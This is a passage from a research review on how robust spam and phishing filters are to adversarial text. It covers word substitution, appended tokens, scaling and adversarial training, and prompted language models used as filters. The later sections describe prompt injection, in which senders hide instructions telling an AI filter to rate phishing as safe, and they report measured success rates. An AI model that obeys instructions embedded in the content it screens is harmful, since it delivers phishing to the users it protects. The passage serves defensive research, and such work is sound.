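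The ranking also depends on how the attacker chooses the words. When Hotoğlu and colleagues deleted words according to the attention weights, the LSTM went from last place to first, with 96.1%, and the transformer went from first to last, with 90.8%. They attribute the LSTM's large losses under the spam-weight attack to the weights having come from the LSTM. That is probably part of the reason, since the other filters faced attacks built with another model. But the replacement method also used the LSTM, and the LSTM again came first, with 96.7% after deletions.

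Replacing words with synonyms did little harm, in contrast to TextFooler's results. Many of the selected words had no synonym, and the program didn't search the alternatives for one that changed the filter's verdict. The small losses are therefore due more to a weak attack than to robust filters.

The sentence attack inserted ham sentences into spam and spam sentences into ham, but a spammer has no reason to do the latter. When the researchers only added a ham sentence to spam, the transformer's accuracy was still 96.3% and the LSTM's was 98.4%. Most of the transformer's collapse to 53.7% came from altered ham. (Some of the published sentence results repeat counts from other rows, including DistilBERT's 69.2%, so the exact values are doubtful.)

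The last column shows how well each filter handles unfamiliar mail, which again isn't evasion in the usual sense. Hotoğlu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 500 spam and 500 ham messages from scratch, so no spam message had an original version that a filter had caught. They tested filters trained on the much older Enron mail. Pretraining seems to help a great deal here, since the five filters without it did worse than chance.

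The published counts use inconsistent labels, so it is unclear what DistilBERT did better. It either caught 98% of the new spam but blocked 56% of the new ham, or caught 44% of the spam and blocked 2% of the ham. Both readings give an accuracy of 71%.

Results from the other two collections suggest that robustness also depends on the emails. The transformer and DistilBERT were more robust on SpamAssassin than on Enron, which Hotoğlu and colleagues attribute to Enron's longer messages. They altered only 0.3% of the words on TREC 2007, and the attacks did less damage there.

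### A linear filter against DistilBERT

Ahmed and Pourmoafi (2026) provide the most closely matched comparison of a word-count filter and a transformer in *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*. They trained a logistic regression on weighted counts of words and word pairs, and trained DistilBERT on a somewhat smaller sample from the same collection of 82,255 emails. They tested both on 275 altered emails that other researchers had made in 2023 with TextFooler and three similar programs.

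| | Logistic regression | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary test mail | 98.6% | 99.0% |
| Accuracy, altered emails | 64.0% | 63.6% |
| Altered phishing missed | 21 of 163 | 15 of 163 |
| Altered legitimate emails blocked | 78 of 112 | 85 of 112 |

One model classifies just one more of the altered emails correctly than the other. Ahmed and Pourmoafi conclude that neither model is meaningfully more robust, and that accuracy on ordinary mail doesn't predict accuracy under attack.

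However, most of the errors were false alarms. Evasion was much less successful than the 64% figure suggests, since logistic regression still caught 87% of the altered phishing and DistilBERT caught 91%. DistilBERT also blocked slightly more legitimate mail, so the two classifiers could be equally good, with DistilBERT simply using a lower threshold for flagging mail. This explanation remains possible because the study didn't compare them at equal false positive rates.

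The study also did not test unaltered versions of the same 275 emails. Some of the drop may come from the change of source, because both filters had learned from other collections. Neither filter faced an attacker who searched for changes that would fool it. Given how well BERT withstood reviews altered to fool other networks, DistilBERT might have done much worse against a direct search, and so might logistic regression.

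Logistic regression gave most weight to words such as "click" and "account", while DistilBERT relied on names and on words whose meaning depends on context. Logistic regression alone misclassified 24 emails and DistilBERT alone misclassified 25, but both misclassified another 75. Even a combined filter that picked the right answer whenever the two disagreed would have classified only 73% of the emails correctly.

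Two other 2026 studies test DistilBERT under attack but report no comparable result for a simpler filter. In *Evaluating Adversarial LLM Rewriting Attacks Against NLP-Based Phishing Detectors*, a student poster by Liu and Stirewalt, DistilBERT's detection of phishing fell from 99.7% to 88.0% after a language model rewrote the emails. Adding harmless words at the start of an email lowered detection to 95.9%, and adding them at the end lowered it to 99.0%. Liu and Stirewalt also trained a logistic regression with 98.6% accuracy but give no figures for it under attack. In *Evasion Attacks*, a DistilBERT spam filter mostly kept its high spam scores after mild substitutions, changed spacing and a short harmless phrase. According to the study, the edits may have been too weak.

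### Attacking each classifier directly

Kulal and colleagues did run a separate search against each of their five phishing classifiers. None was a transformer, but all five received the same input, averaged Word2Vec embeddings, so the differences must come from the classifiers and their training. Without spelling correction, DeepWordBug's misspellings got these shares of previously detected phishing through:

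| Classifier | Attack success rate | Words changed in successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 97.4% | 18.8% |
| Logistic regression | 96.6% | 30.4% |
| Small neural network | 69.1% | 26.7% |
| Random forest | 60.2% | 18.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 21.4% | 9.6% |

The support vector machine was non-linear and so more expressive than logistic regression, but it was no harder to evade. The small neural network was harder to evade than either, though the attack still succeeded more than two-thirds of the time.

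The nearest-neighbour classifier labels an email by its three most similar training emails. Its apparent strength may come from how it scores emails. If all three neighbours are phishing, the score is 100% however close they are, so deleting a word often won't change it. A search that ranks words by the drop in score then can't rank them. The attacks that succeeded also changed few words, which suggests they worked mainly on emails already close to the decision boundary. An attacker might do better by searching against the logistic regression and sending the resulting email to the nearest-neighbour classifier, but Kulal and colleagues don't report such a test.

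None of these comparisons includes naive Bayes. Hotoğlu and colleagues describe a 2019 study, co-written by two of them, that attacked naive Bayes and a support vector machine. In that study, disguising words had limited effects, while adding and replacing words did serious damage. In their own study of neural filters, inserting letters did far more damage than substituting synonyms. Because the two studies used different attacks, comparing them can't show whether naive Bayes or a neural filter is harder to evade. A fair comparison would require a separate search for attacks against each filter, with the same limit on queries and the same share of ham blocked.

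## Whether larger language models resist better

Isolating the effect of size requires a family of models that share a design and training text and differ only in their number of parameters, so comparing word-count filters with neural networks can't do it. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues used two such families in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), and spam filtering was one of their tasks.

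### Spam filters of many sizes

Howe and colleagues got most of their results from Pythia, a set of open language models with the same architecture, all pretrained on the same 300 billion tokens. They replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a classification, producing classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They did the same with Qwen2.5, a newer and more capable family, at sizes from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. The Qwen2.5 models are less closely matched, since the researchers estimate that the smallest was pretrained on 18 trillion tokens and the others on 10.5 trillion.

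They then fine-tuned each model on 20,000 labelled examples per task. The mail came from the collection that Metsis and colleagues used in their 2006 comparison of naive Bayes filters. For four of the tasks, the table gives the lowest accuracy they measured without an attack.

| Task | Pythia, 7.6 million | Pythia, 11.6 billion | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam or ham | 98.0% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
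| Positive or negative film review | 86.1% | 95.5% | 95.0% | 96.5% |
| Less harmful of two chatbot conversations | 59.4% | 68.8% | 66.8% | 71.0% |
| Longer of two words | 87.6% | 96.0% | – | – |

On ordinary mail, a Pythia spam filter 1,500 times larger scores one percentage point higher, so tests without adversarial spam would give little reason to pay for the larger model.

Howe and colleagues used three attacks that add tokens to the end of the text. The simplest, RandomToken, adds ten random tokens and draws new sets until the classifier makes a mistake or it has tried 1,280 sets. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) is a white-box attack that starts from ten arbitrary tokens. In each iteration, it uses the model's gradients to find promising single-token replacements, tests a batch of them and keeps the best. BEAST needs only the classifier's scores. It builds a string of 25 tokens one at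 a time. At each step, it extends each of its seven best strings in seven ways and keeps the best seven of the 49 results.

The attack adds mostly gibberish tokens below the original message, which stays in place. It therefore resembles the good-word attack, and the experiment doesn't test rewording. It is stronger than a reusable word list in one respect, because it runs a separate search for each message. The success rates also include ham misclassified as spam after the attack.

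A filter might detect the gibberish itself by measuring perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns low probability to a text's words. This didn't work well against BEAST. The attack raised the average perplexity of only nine of 21 sampled texts, and perplexity varied so much among ordinary texts that any threshold would have caused many errors.

### Size without adversarial training

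On film reviews, larger models were much harder to fool. Ten iterations of GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, the attack succeeded more often against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against the one with 124 million. On the word-length task, size made no visible difference. Qwen2.5 models also seemed to gain some robustness with size on film reviews, but not on spam.

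Larger models were more robust on some tasks, but their better accuracy on ordinary text doesn't explain why. Accuracy also rose with size on the word-length task, but robustness didn't.

More computing power helped the attacker much more predictably than size helped the defender. Howe and colleagues fitted the success rate ρ to the amount of computing κ with the formula

ρ / (1 − ρ) = 10ᵇ · κᵃ

where a and b are constants for a given model, task and attack. Doubling the computing multiplies the odds of success by 2ᵃ. If a is 1 and the attack succeeds 10% of the time, its odds are 1 to 9, and doubling the computing raises them to 2 to 9, a success rate of 18%. Larger models often had a smaller a, so that extra computing gained the attacker less. Spam was an exception under BEAST. In both families, extra computing paid off faster against the larger spam filters.

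Two 2026 studies of newer models also found that larger models can be more vulnerable to added text. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested attacks on reward models, which score the quality of chatbot answers, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Inserted sentences succeeded more often as size increased, although the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust overall.

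*Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (2026) used Qwen3.5 models as hate-speech moderators and attacked them with rebuttals that dispute a verdict in the style of a human annotator. These are its results on one of two datasets:

| Model | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under the combined attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 64.8% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 74.5% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 78.8% | 19.6% |

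The smallest model's 42.6% is misleading because under attack it called nearly everything hateful, getting 80% of the hateful posts right but only 5% of the normal ones. The two larger models didn't have such a strong bias, and the larger of the two still did worse under attack. A model that follows arguments better may also be easier to persuade with a bad one, but the size comparison doesn't test that explanation.

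### Adversarial training, round by round

Howe and colleagues next trained their classifiers to resist GCG. They started from the fine-tuned models and an empty pool of attacked examples, then repeated the same steps each round.

First, they attacked 200 training examples, searching for tokens that would fool the current version of the model, and added the results to the pool with their correct labels. Then they assembled 1,000 examples for the model to train on. In the first round, these were the 200 attacked examples and 800 clean ones. The number of attacked examples grew by 200 each round until it reached its limit of 800 in the fourth. After that, the pool held more than they needed, so they sampled from it, favouring recent examples and those on which the model did worst. Finally, they trained the model on the 1,000 examples and saved a copy for testing.

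Attacking the current model each time matters because the attacker can respond to what the model has just learned. The search grew from 8 to 64 iterations during training because a partly trained model soon withstood a search of fixed strength. Larger models went through fewer rounds, from 60 for the smallest to five for the largest, to keep total compute similar.

Adversarial training worked at every model size. On several tasks, the attacks' success rate fell from over 90% to under 20% within five rounds, and below 5% with enough rounds. On spam, an attack using a millionth of the model's pretraining compute succeeded half the time before adversarial training, and less than 10% of the time after adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute. For Pythia, the same fraction of pretraining compute allows about the same number of attack iterations at any size, because the compute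 for pretraining and for each attack iteration both grow in proportion to the number of parameters. Accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved, whereas the non-negative constraint on linear filters lowered it by several percentage points or more.

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and so fewer attacked examples, to reach a given level of robustness. They still needed more computing, because the computing per round grows roughly in proportion to the model's size. If the largest Pythia model needed only a tenth as many rounds as the smallest, its training would still take about 150 times as much computing. Some of the larger models' lead also existed before adversarial training. Where they started out more robust, they kept their lead but didn't increase it.

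*On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (Liu, de Rijke and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in neural search engines with 0.5 to 87 million parameters. Under ordinary training, resistance to attack varied erratically with size. After adversarial training, it improved smoothly with size, as expected if extra capacity helps mainly when models are trained for robustness. The study also tested the models on unfamiliar kinds of text, where more training data helped more than extra parameters did.

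### The same trick in another place

A spammer can use a different search from the one a model was trained against, or put the added text somewhere else. Training against GCG also protected against BEAST, the weaker attack, at every model size. Training against random tokens helped much less. It cut GCG's success rate from above 95% to below 75% for small Pythia models, and by even less for larger ones. Howe and colleagues suspect that the small models learned to treat a strange ending as suspicious, and that this was less useful for the larger ones.

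They also moved the added tokens from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through. Larger Pythia spam filters kept most of their robustness. Smaller ones improved more slowly as training went on, and some stopped improving. A large model wasn't always necessary, since even the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters handled the new position on the spam task.

When the tokens came at the start of the message, no model of any size was reliably robust. Howe and colleagues ran this resource-intensive test only once, so the exact rates are uncertain. They didn't try training the models on messages with tokens at the start, which a defender could do. But the result resembles the one for character disguises, where training protected BERT mainly against disguises similar to those in its training data.

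### Attack and defence computing

Whether adversarial training is worth its cost depends on how much it raises the attacker's. Howe and colleagues plotted the computing spent on adversarial training against the computing an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time on a single message. Both axes are logarithmic, and each model size has its own curve. If D is the defender's computing, A is the attacker's and s is the slope of the curve, then approximately

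A = constant · Dˢ

With a slope of 1, a defender who doubles their compute, D, forces the attacker to double theirs, A, to keep the same success rate. With a slope of 0.5, doubling D multiplies A by only 1.41, so the defender has to quadruple D to double A. On spam, the slope was below 1 for every Pythia model, so an attacker could keep the same success rate while increasing compute more slowly than the defender. The defender was at a greater disadvantage when the attack differed from the one used in training.

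The curves also shifted up and to the left as models grew, meaning that after a given amount of adversarial training, a larger model took more compute to attack. Howe and colleagues conclude that if this trend continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more compute than defending it.

The slopes are reasonable evidence about appended tokens and Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, but the eventual reversal is much more speculative. Part of the upward shift comes from measuring attacks by the computing they use. Every step of an attack runs the target model, which takes more computing when the model is larger. Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took similar numbers of iterations to fool, so the extra computing needed to attack a large one came mostly from running it. When a spammer tests messages on a mail provider's filter, the provider supplies that computing.

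The defender's axis also leaves out the compute needed to pretrain the larger model and to run it on every incoming message. On the other hand, the plot counts the attacker's compute for only one message. A spammer who had to run a new search for each of a million messages would need about a million times as much, while the provider trains the filter once. If one string of tokens worked on many messages, the spammer would avoid most of this compute, but Howe and colleagues didn't look for reusable strings.

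Howe and colleagues tested on 500 examples, so a success rate of 2% means only about ten messages. A better search method for either the attacker or the defender would also change the results. They point out that GCG is an inefficient way to produce training examples, so more efficient ones might favour the defender.

### Replaced words in misinformation

Most of the evidence on how model size affects resistance to changes in the text itself comes from tasks other than spam. *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2024) introduced BODEGA, a benchmark for attacks on misinformation classifiers. It tested eight attacks on a BiLSTM (an LSTM that reads text in both directions) with a million parameters, BERT, and two versions of Google's Gemma with 2 and 7 billion parameters. Most of the attacks replaced words, one altered characters and one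 paraphrased whole texts. Attackers saw the classifier's scores and could submit unlimited queries.

BODEGA gives each altered text a score of

success · similarity of meaning · similarity of characters

where success is 1 if the verdict changed and 0 if it didn't, and the similarities run from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that half the attacks succeeded. The table shows the best attack's average score when the aim was to make correctly detected misinformation pass, which is the closest equivalent to evading a spam filter. Lower scores mean a more robust classifier.

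| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma, 2 billion | Gemma, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Propaganda | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Fact-checking | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The smallest model was the least robust on every task, but BERT was the most robust on three of the four. The largest gap was in fact-checking, where the best attack scored 27% higher against the larger Gemma than against BERT. On hyperpartisan news, the larger Gemma was much more robust than BERT, and the best attack against it took about 2,300 queries per article, three times as many as against BERT.

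Przybyła and colleagues' conclusion that smaller models may suit adversarial settings better looks too strong. When they counted mistakes in either direction, the larger Gemma did better than BERT on two tasks, about as well on rumours and worse only on fact-checking. BERT and Gemma also differ in architecture and pretraining, and the researchers fine-tuned all of BERT's weights but only a small set of added parameters in Gemma. The two Gemma models make a cleaner comparison, and the larger one was more robust on two tasks and less robust on the other two.

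### Rewording by a language model

The same benchmark later served for an attack much closer to machine-reworded spam. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, limited the attacker to 50 queries per text, a plausible number for a social media account. A small language model rephrased the text piece by piece in a more formal or less formal style. One version of the attack submitted these rephrasings as they were, while a more careful one split them into small changes and searched for a combination that worked. With the first version, these shares of texts got a different verdict:

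| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma, 2 billion | Gemma, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 43.3% | 30.0% | 22.5% | 23.3% |
| Propaganda | 75.5% | 56.3% | 73.3% | 74.8% |
| Fact-checking | 79.0% | 64.4% | 56.5% | 54.8% |
| Rumours | 28.9% | 17.1% | 21.7% | 21.9% |

The two Gemma models are within two percentage points of each other on every task, so more than tripling the number of parameters had almost no effect on resistance to rewording. Whether BERT or Gemma resists better depends on the task.

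The answer also depends on the attack. In fact-checking, a word-replacement attack with the same limit of 50 queries changed 30.9% of BERT's verdicts and 33.1% of the larger Gemma's, a difference of nine texts. Rephrasing changed almost ten percentage points more of BERT's verdicts than Gemma's. A larger pretrained model may therefore resist rephrasing better even where it has no advantage against word replacement, but one task is weak evidence. The propaganda figures are less trustworthy because successful rephrasings there had an average similarity to the originals of only 0.41 to 0.56 on an automatic measure of meaning.

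Synonym attacks on other model families give similarly mixed results. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) tested Google's T5 models from 60 million to 11 billion parameters and found that attacks succeeded most often against a mid-sized one, with 770 million. In the OPT family, larger models were consistently harder to fool.

Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, attacked classifiers of hate speech, political bias and gender bias with TextFooler and a similar program. Averaged over the three tasks, the attack success rate was 46.5% for BERT and 49.2% for a version three times larger. For RoBERTa it was 41.5% and 40.6%, and for three sizes of GPT-2 it was 43.9%, 40.5% and 44.2%. (The paper's text describes a decrease with size for BERT, contradicting its own table.) When the models had first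 trained on one of the related tasks, the largest in each family was harder to fool than the smallest, by two to four percentage points. Size therefore had a small effect that depended on how the models had trained.

### Paraphrase without an attacker

Most reworded spam isn't written by searching for text that gets past one particular filter, so how models of different sizes handle ordinary changes of wording also matters. *FLUKE* (2025) made such changes to mathematics questions for Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. On its measure of "unrobustness", where lower is better, spelling changes scored 10% for the smallest model and 2% for the other two. Changes between active and passive voice scored 11%, 2% and 6%, in order of size. Negation remained difficult at every size, at 22%, 17% and 18%. Almost all the improvement came between 8 and 70 billion parameters, and the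 largest model did worse than the middle one on seven of the 11 types of change.

Guard models, which check a chatbot's answers for harmful content, are a closer parallel to spam filters. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, had a language model paraphrase answers and counted how often at least one paraphrase of an answer changed the guard model's verdict. They then trained the guard models to be consistent by computing a single target score from the scores of each answer's paraphrases and adjusting the model to bring every paraphrase's score closer to it. This training requires no human labels. The table averages the rates of changed verdicts for answers that the model had rated confidently safe, confidently unsafe and in between.

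| Guard model | Smaller, before training | Larger, before training | Smaller, after training | Larger, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (1 and 8 billion) | 50.9% | 44.5% | 18.2% | 24.7% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (2 and 8 billion) | 28.4% | 27.9% | 15.2% | 9.1% |
| ShieldGemma (2 and 9 billion) | 35.0% | 29.8% | 6.5% | 15.7% |

Before training, the larger model in each family was slightly more consistent. Training affected consistency much more than size did, and after training the smaller model was more consistent in two of the three families.

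The answers that a model confidently rated unsafe are the most relevant to spam filtering, because a changed verdict on one of them is like a paraphrase that gets obvious spam delivered. Before training, the verdict changed on 75% of these answers with the smaller Llama Guard and 50% with the larger. With Granite Guardian, it changed on 36% for the smaller model and 60% for the larger. These rates are probably based on very few answers (the exact figure of 35.71% would fit 5 out of 14), so they are weak evidence about the effect of size.

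Whether consistency was useful depended on the target. When Pinneri and Louizos used the plain average of the paraphrases' scores as the target, verdicts changed least often. This was partly because the models had drifted towards calling everything safe, and their accuracy fell. The results in the table come from a more cautious target, which usually leans towards the less safe scores. With it, accuracy rose for five of the six models and fell by 0.1 percentage points for the smaller Granite Guardian.

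## Prompted language models as spam filters

Most of the classifiers discussed so far learned their task from labelled examples. A filter can also work by asking a general language model, in ordinary words, whether a message is spam. Such models are the most expressive filters in use, because they process the whole text in order and have learned a great deal about what messages mean from pretraining. Unlike word-count filters, they also follow instructions, so a sender can try to change the model's answer by including instructions in the message.

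### A verdict without training on spam

A program puts a written instruction, called the prompt, before the email and gives both to the model. The model computes a probability for each possible next token. The program picks one, usually the most likely, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The program must then turn the answer into a label. Malik, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *JEV vs. LLMs*, asked for a label, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a short reason. If the label line was missing, their program used whichever of the two labels appeared first in the answer. If it couldn't read a confidence, it assumed 0.5.

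Prompting a language model to classify emails is called zero-shot classification if the prompt contains no labelled examples and few-shot classification if it contains a few. Neither changes the model's weights. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov tested both on 100 emails in *LLM-Powered Intent-Based Categorization of Phishing Emails* (2025). Without examples, GPT-4o-mini classified 97% correctly, Claude 3.5 Haiku 96%, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) 90% and an older Qwen model (7 billion) 44%. Adding examples left GPT-4o-mini's accuracy unchanged, raised Phi-4's slightly, lowered Claude's and cut Qwen's to 2%. In some tests, Qwen failed because it didn't answer in the required format.

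These scores may be slightly too high. In early trials the models sometimes recognised legitimate emails as part of the public Enron collection, so Eilertsen and colleagues removed emails that mentioned the company. Any older public collection may have been in a model's pretraining text.

Eilertsen and colleagues also tested whether models could identify what the sender of each phishing email wanted the reader to do: open an attachment, follow a link or continue through another channel, such as the telephone. GPT-4o-mini chose the right category for 86% of the phishing emails. The ability to recognize what the sender wants is the main reason to expect prompted models to withstand rewording. "Refinance free" and "restructure complimentary" share no words but make the same offer, and a paraphrase that dropped the offer would be useless to the sender. However, listing the categories in the prompt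 didn't make the models better at detecting phishing, and the study didn't test reworded emails.

### Original and rephrased mail

Tóth, Bisztray and Dubniczky (2025), in *Constructing and Benchmarking*, tested prompted language models as spam filters. They gathered about 3,000 phishing, spam and legitimate emails from work and personal accounts, and added some from older public collections. (The paper also gives 3,000 as the number in each class, but its later totals fit the smaller dataset.) The phishing emails include simulated ones that companies had sent to train their staff.

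GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat and a mixture of other models then rephrased the emails. The prompt required them to keep the meaning, intent and emotional tone, and to leave links, names, dates and numbers unchanged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had not rephrased any emails, sorted every version into the three classes. Its input consisted of the sender, subject, body, links and attachment names.

| Version | Accuracy, three classes | F1, phishing | F1, spam | F1, legitimate | Accuracy, phishing and spam merged |
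|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9% | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 69.5% |
| Rephrased by DeepSeek-Chat | 66.3% | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 69.0% |
| Rephrased by GPT-4o | 66.9% | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 69.3% |
| Rephrased by various models | 67.0% | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 69.6% |

Rephrasing made almost no difference to Claude's results in Tóth and colleagues' test, whereas it had clearly weakened word-count filters in Afane and colleagues' test. But Afane and colleagues had threats and deadlines removed, while Tóth and colleagues kept the emotional tone, so Claude could still use any urgency in the original. No one searched for a version that Claude would let through. Rephrasing could also have made Claude catch some emails it had missed and miss others it had caught, with little effect on the totals.

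The low overall accuracy comes from spam. Merging the phishing and spam classes removes every confusion between them but raises accuracy on the original emails by only 2.6 percentage points, so about 92% of the errors are between unwanted and legitimate mail. Tóth and colleagues' own figures therefore contradict their statement that most errors were confusions between phishing and spam. Since Claude recognised phishing so well, most of the remaining errors must involve ordinary spam, and the study reports that Claude labelled many spam messages legitimate.

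### The same text with two labels

Phishing relies on deception, which often shows in the text, for example when a message claims to come from a bank but links somewhere else. A shoe advertisement can be spam without deceiving anyone. It is legitimate mail for a customer who subscribed, but spam for a stranger whose address the shop bought. Both copies have the same words and meaning, so a filter given only the text must classify them the same way.

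If a share q of the copies of some text is unwanted, any filter that reads only the text has an error rate on those copies of at least the smaller of q and 1 − q. For example, if 40% of the copies are unwanted, passing them all gives a 40% error rate and blocking them all gives 60%. A larger model can't do better unless it gets other information, such as whether the recipient has ever bought from the sender.

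A trained filter has the advantage of learning from labels what the people who supplied them count as spam. A personal filter, for example, can learn that its owner never wants advertisements for shoes. A zero-shot model relies only on a general definition of spam, and Tóth and colleagues note that the definition varies between users. The 0.21 may therefore partly reflect disagreement about what counts as spam.

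Even for phishing, accuracy depends heavily on which parts of an email the model receives. In November 2026, Malik and colleagues tested newer models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick, on 1,500 emails. The models received the sender, the subject and a few summary fields, such as an urgency score and the number of spelling mistakes, but not the body. The most accurate system, a specialised decision model called Jev 1.13, classified only 79.7% of the emails correctly. It caught 98% of the phishing but, judging by its published scores, also blocked about 38% of the legitimate mail.

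### The prompt as a threshold

A prompted model has no single built-in threshold for blocking email, and how much it blocks depends partly on the wording of the prompt. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 phishing and 1,000 legitimate emails under ten prompts. The emails were synthetic, but the phishing links were real. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which newer models had overtaken by late 2026. Averaged over the models, a prompt that put security first let through 7% of the phishing emails and blocked 57% of the legitimate ones. A prompt that stressed efficiency let through 55% of the phishing emails and blocked 26% of the legitimate ones. GPT-4o-mini missed less than 1% of the phishing emails under one prompt and 97% under another.

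Litvak then used prompts to tell the models which evidence to rely on. The most important evidence was whether the sender's domain, the part of the address after the @ sign, matched the domain of the links. With such a prompt, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of the phishing and blocked only 3.8% of the legitimate mail.

But a sender can register a domain for about $10 a year and use it for both the address and the link. The collection contained 73 phishing emails of this kind. Averaged over all models, the domain-matching prompt caught 84.6% of the other phishing emails but only 43.1% of these. A minimal prompt that didn't mention domains caught 54.9% of the others and 81.2% of these. Most of the models could evidently detect these emails, but the domain-matching instruction led them to overweight one feature that the sender controls. The prompt in effect turned a very expressive model into a simple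 filter. The prompt also did badly on legitimate emails that link to another company's site, as many do. In a separate test on 100 of these, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72%.

Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 94.6% of the phishing under the general prompts and 75.4% under domain matching. But the share of legitimate mail it blocked also fell, from 81% to less than 3%, so much of the change amounts to a higher threshold for blocking mail. The drop in detection is therefore misleading as support for what Litvak also claims, that narrow instructions can harm models that are already good detectors.

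Another prompt allowed the models to block an email with matching domains if something else looked suspicious. Gemini 2.5 Flash then caught 57.5% of the 73 emails, up from 6.8%, while blocking 2.8% of the legitimate mail. With the same prompt, Haiku blocked 67.6% of the legitimate mail. Some emails still got past several models, partly because they contained no suspicious request. They invited the reader to look at a proposal or meeting notes, and only the linked page requested a password, so a filter that judges an email by its requests would miss that request.

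### Instructions inside the message

A naive Bayes filter gives each word in a sentence addressed to it the usual weight. A prompted model receives the operator's instruction and the sender's message as one sequence of tokens, and it has learned to follow instructions in its input. A sender can therefore add text telling the model to classify the message as safe, which is called prompt injection. Like a good-word attack, prompt injection leaves the original spam in place, but it relies on the meaning of the added text rather than its word frequencies.

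Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*. They added one such instruction to 1,000 phishing emails. For a second test, they took phishing emails that all three models had caught and had GPT-4o rephrase them in businesslike language. They kept 189 usable results and made six versions of each, every version with a different kind of instruction added, for a total of 1,134 emails.

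| Share of phishing missed | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 emails with one added instruction | 4.2% | 1.3% | 12.3% |
| 189 rephrased emails, no instruction | 4.2% | 12.7% | 0.0% |
| The same 189 with six kinds of instruction | 1.1% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

The first row may overstate the danger, because Hasan and colleagues don't report how many of the 1,000 emails each model missed without the instruction. Some of Grok-3's 12.3% could be ordinary mistakes. The other two rows are easier to compare because they use the same rephrased emails. Adding instructions made Grok-3 miss slightly more of them but made GPT-4o and Claude miss fewer, probably because honest senders don't tell a filter what to decide, so the instruction itself is evidence of phishing. But these instructions were blunt and openly worded, and no one tailored them to a particular model.

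Even these models' classifications depend partly on how a message is written. The same study tested translation, which changes every word but is supposed to keep the meaning. When the researchers translated 170 legitimate emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi, the share that Claude blocked rose from 2.4% to an average of 24.1%, and the share that GPT-4o blocked rose from 10.0% to 13.7%.

Injection can be far more effective in related tasks. In *SecureCAI* (2026), attacks on an unprotected assistant for security analysts succeeded 80.4% of the time. Special training cut this to 3.2–5.1%, depending on the type of attack. Filtering suspicious inputs lowered performance on ordinary work by an average of 15%, because legitimate security data often resembles an attack. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) reports successful injections against models that detect phishing websites. Its proposed defence strengthens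 the prompt, looks up known legitimate sites and checks the model's output before accepting it.

### Hidden text in real mail

Senders hide instructions to a filter, for instance in tiny type or in the background colour, because they would make a human reader suspicious. *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2025) describes a suspected case from August 2025, in a fake warning about an expiring password. The following month, a fake Booking.com invoice contained hidden text that told language models to rate it harmless, according to SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*.

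In *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, Scholten and Filar (2026) report a more elaborate attempt, a phishing email containing inconspicuous text that imitated technical data from a browser and was written as if the model itself were speaking. Both work for the email security company Sublime Security, whose system caught the email. The system also had other evidence, including an unknown sender, a misleading link and an unrelated conversation pasted at the end.

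Bertiger and Wescott, also of Sublime Security, put such commands at less than 1% of the injection attempts they saw. Most hidden text was innocent material, such as the small print from a sportswear newsletter or a passage from a romance novel. This is the good-word attack again, but a language model can respond to it differently from a linear filter. The company's AI analyst flagged the irrelevant passage from the novel as a sign of evasion. Wescott told IT Brew that he had seen a few dozen distinct cases in one week and none that worked. These figures leave out any attacks the company failed to detect.

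Microsoft (2026) searched emails for instructions written in invisible characters. On February 9, 2026, the number of matching emails jumped from about 21,000 a day to more than 1.3 million. In the emails Microsoft sampled, the sender had used the characters to split words such as "funding", an older trick that can disrupt a filter's tokens. None of the sampled emails contained hidden instructions. Other evidence, such as the reputation of senders and links, was enough to flag over 99% of the emails.

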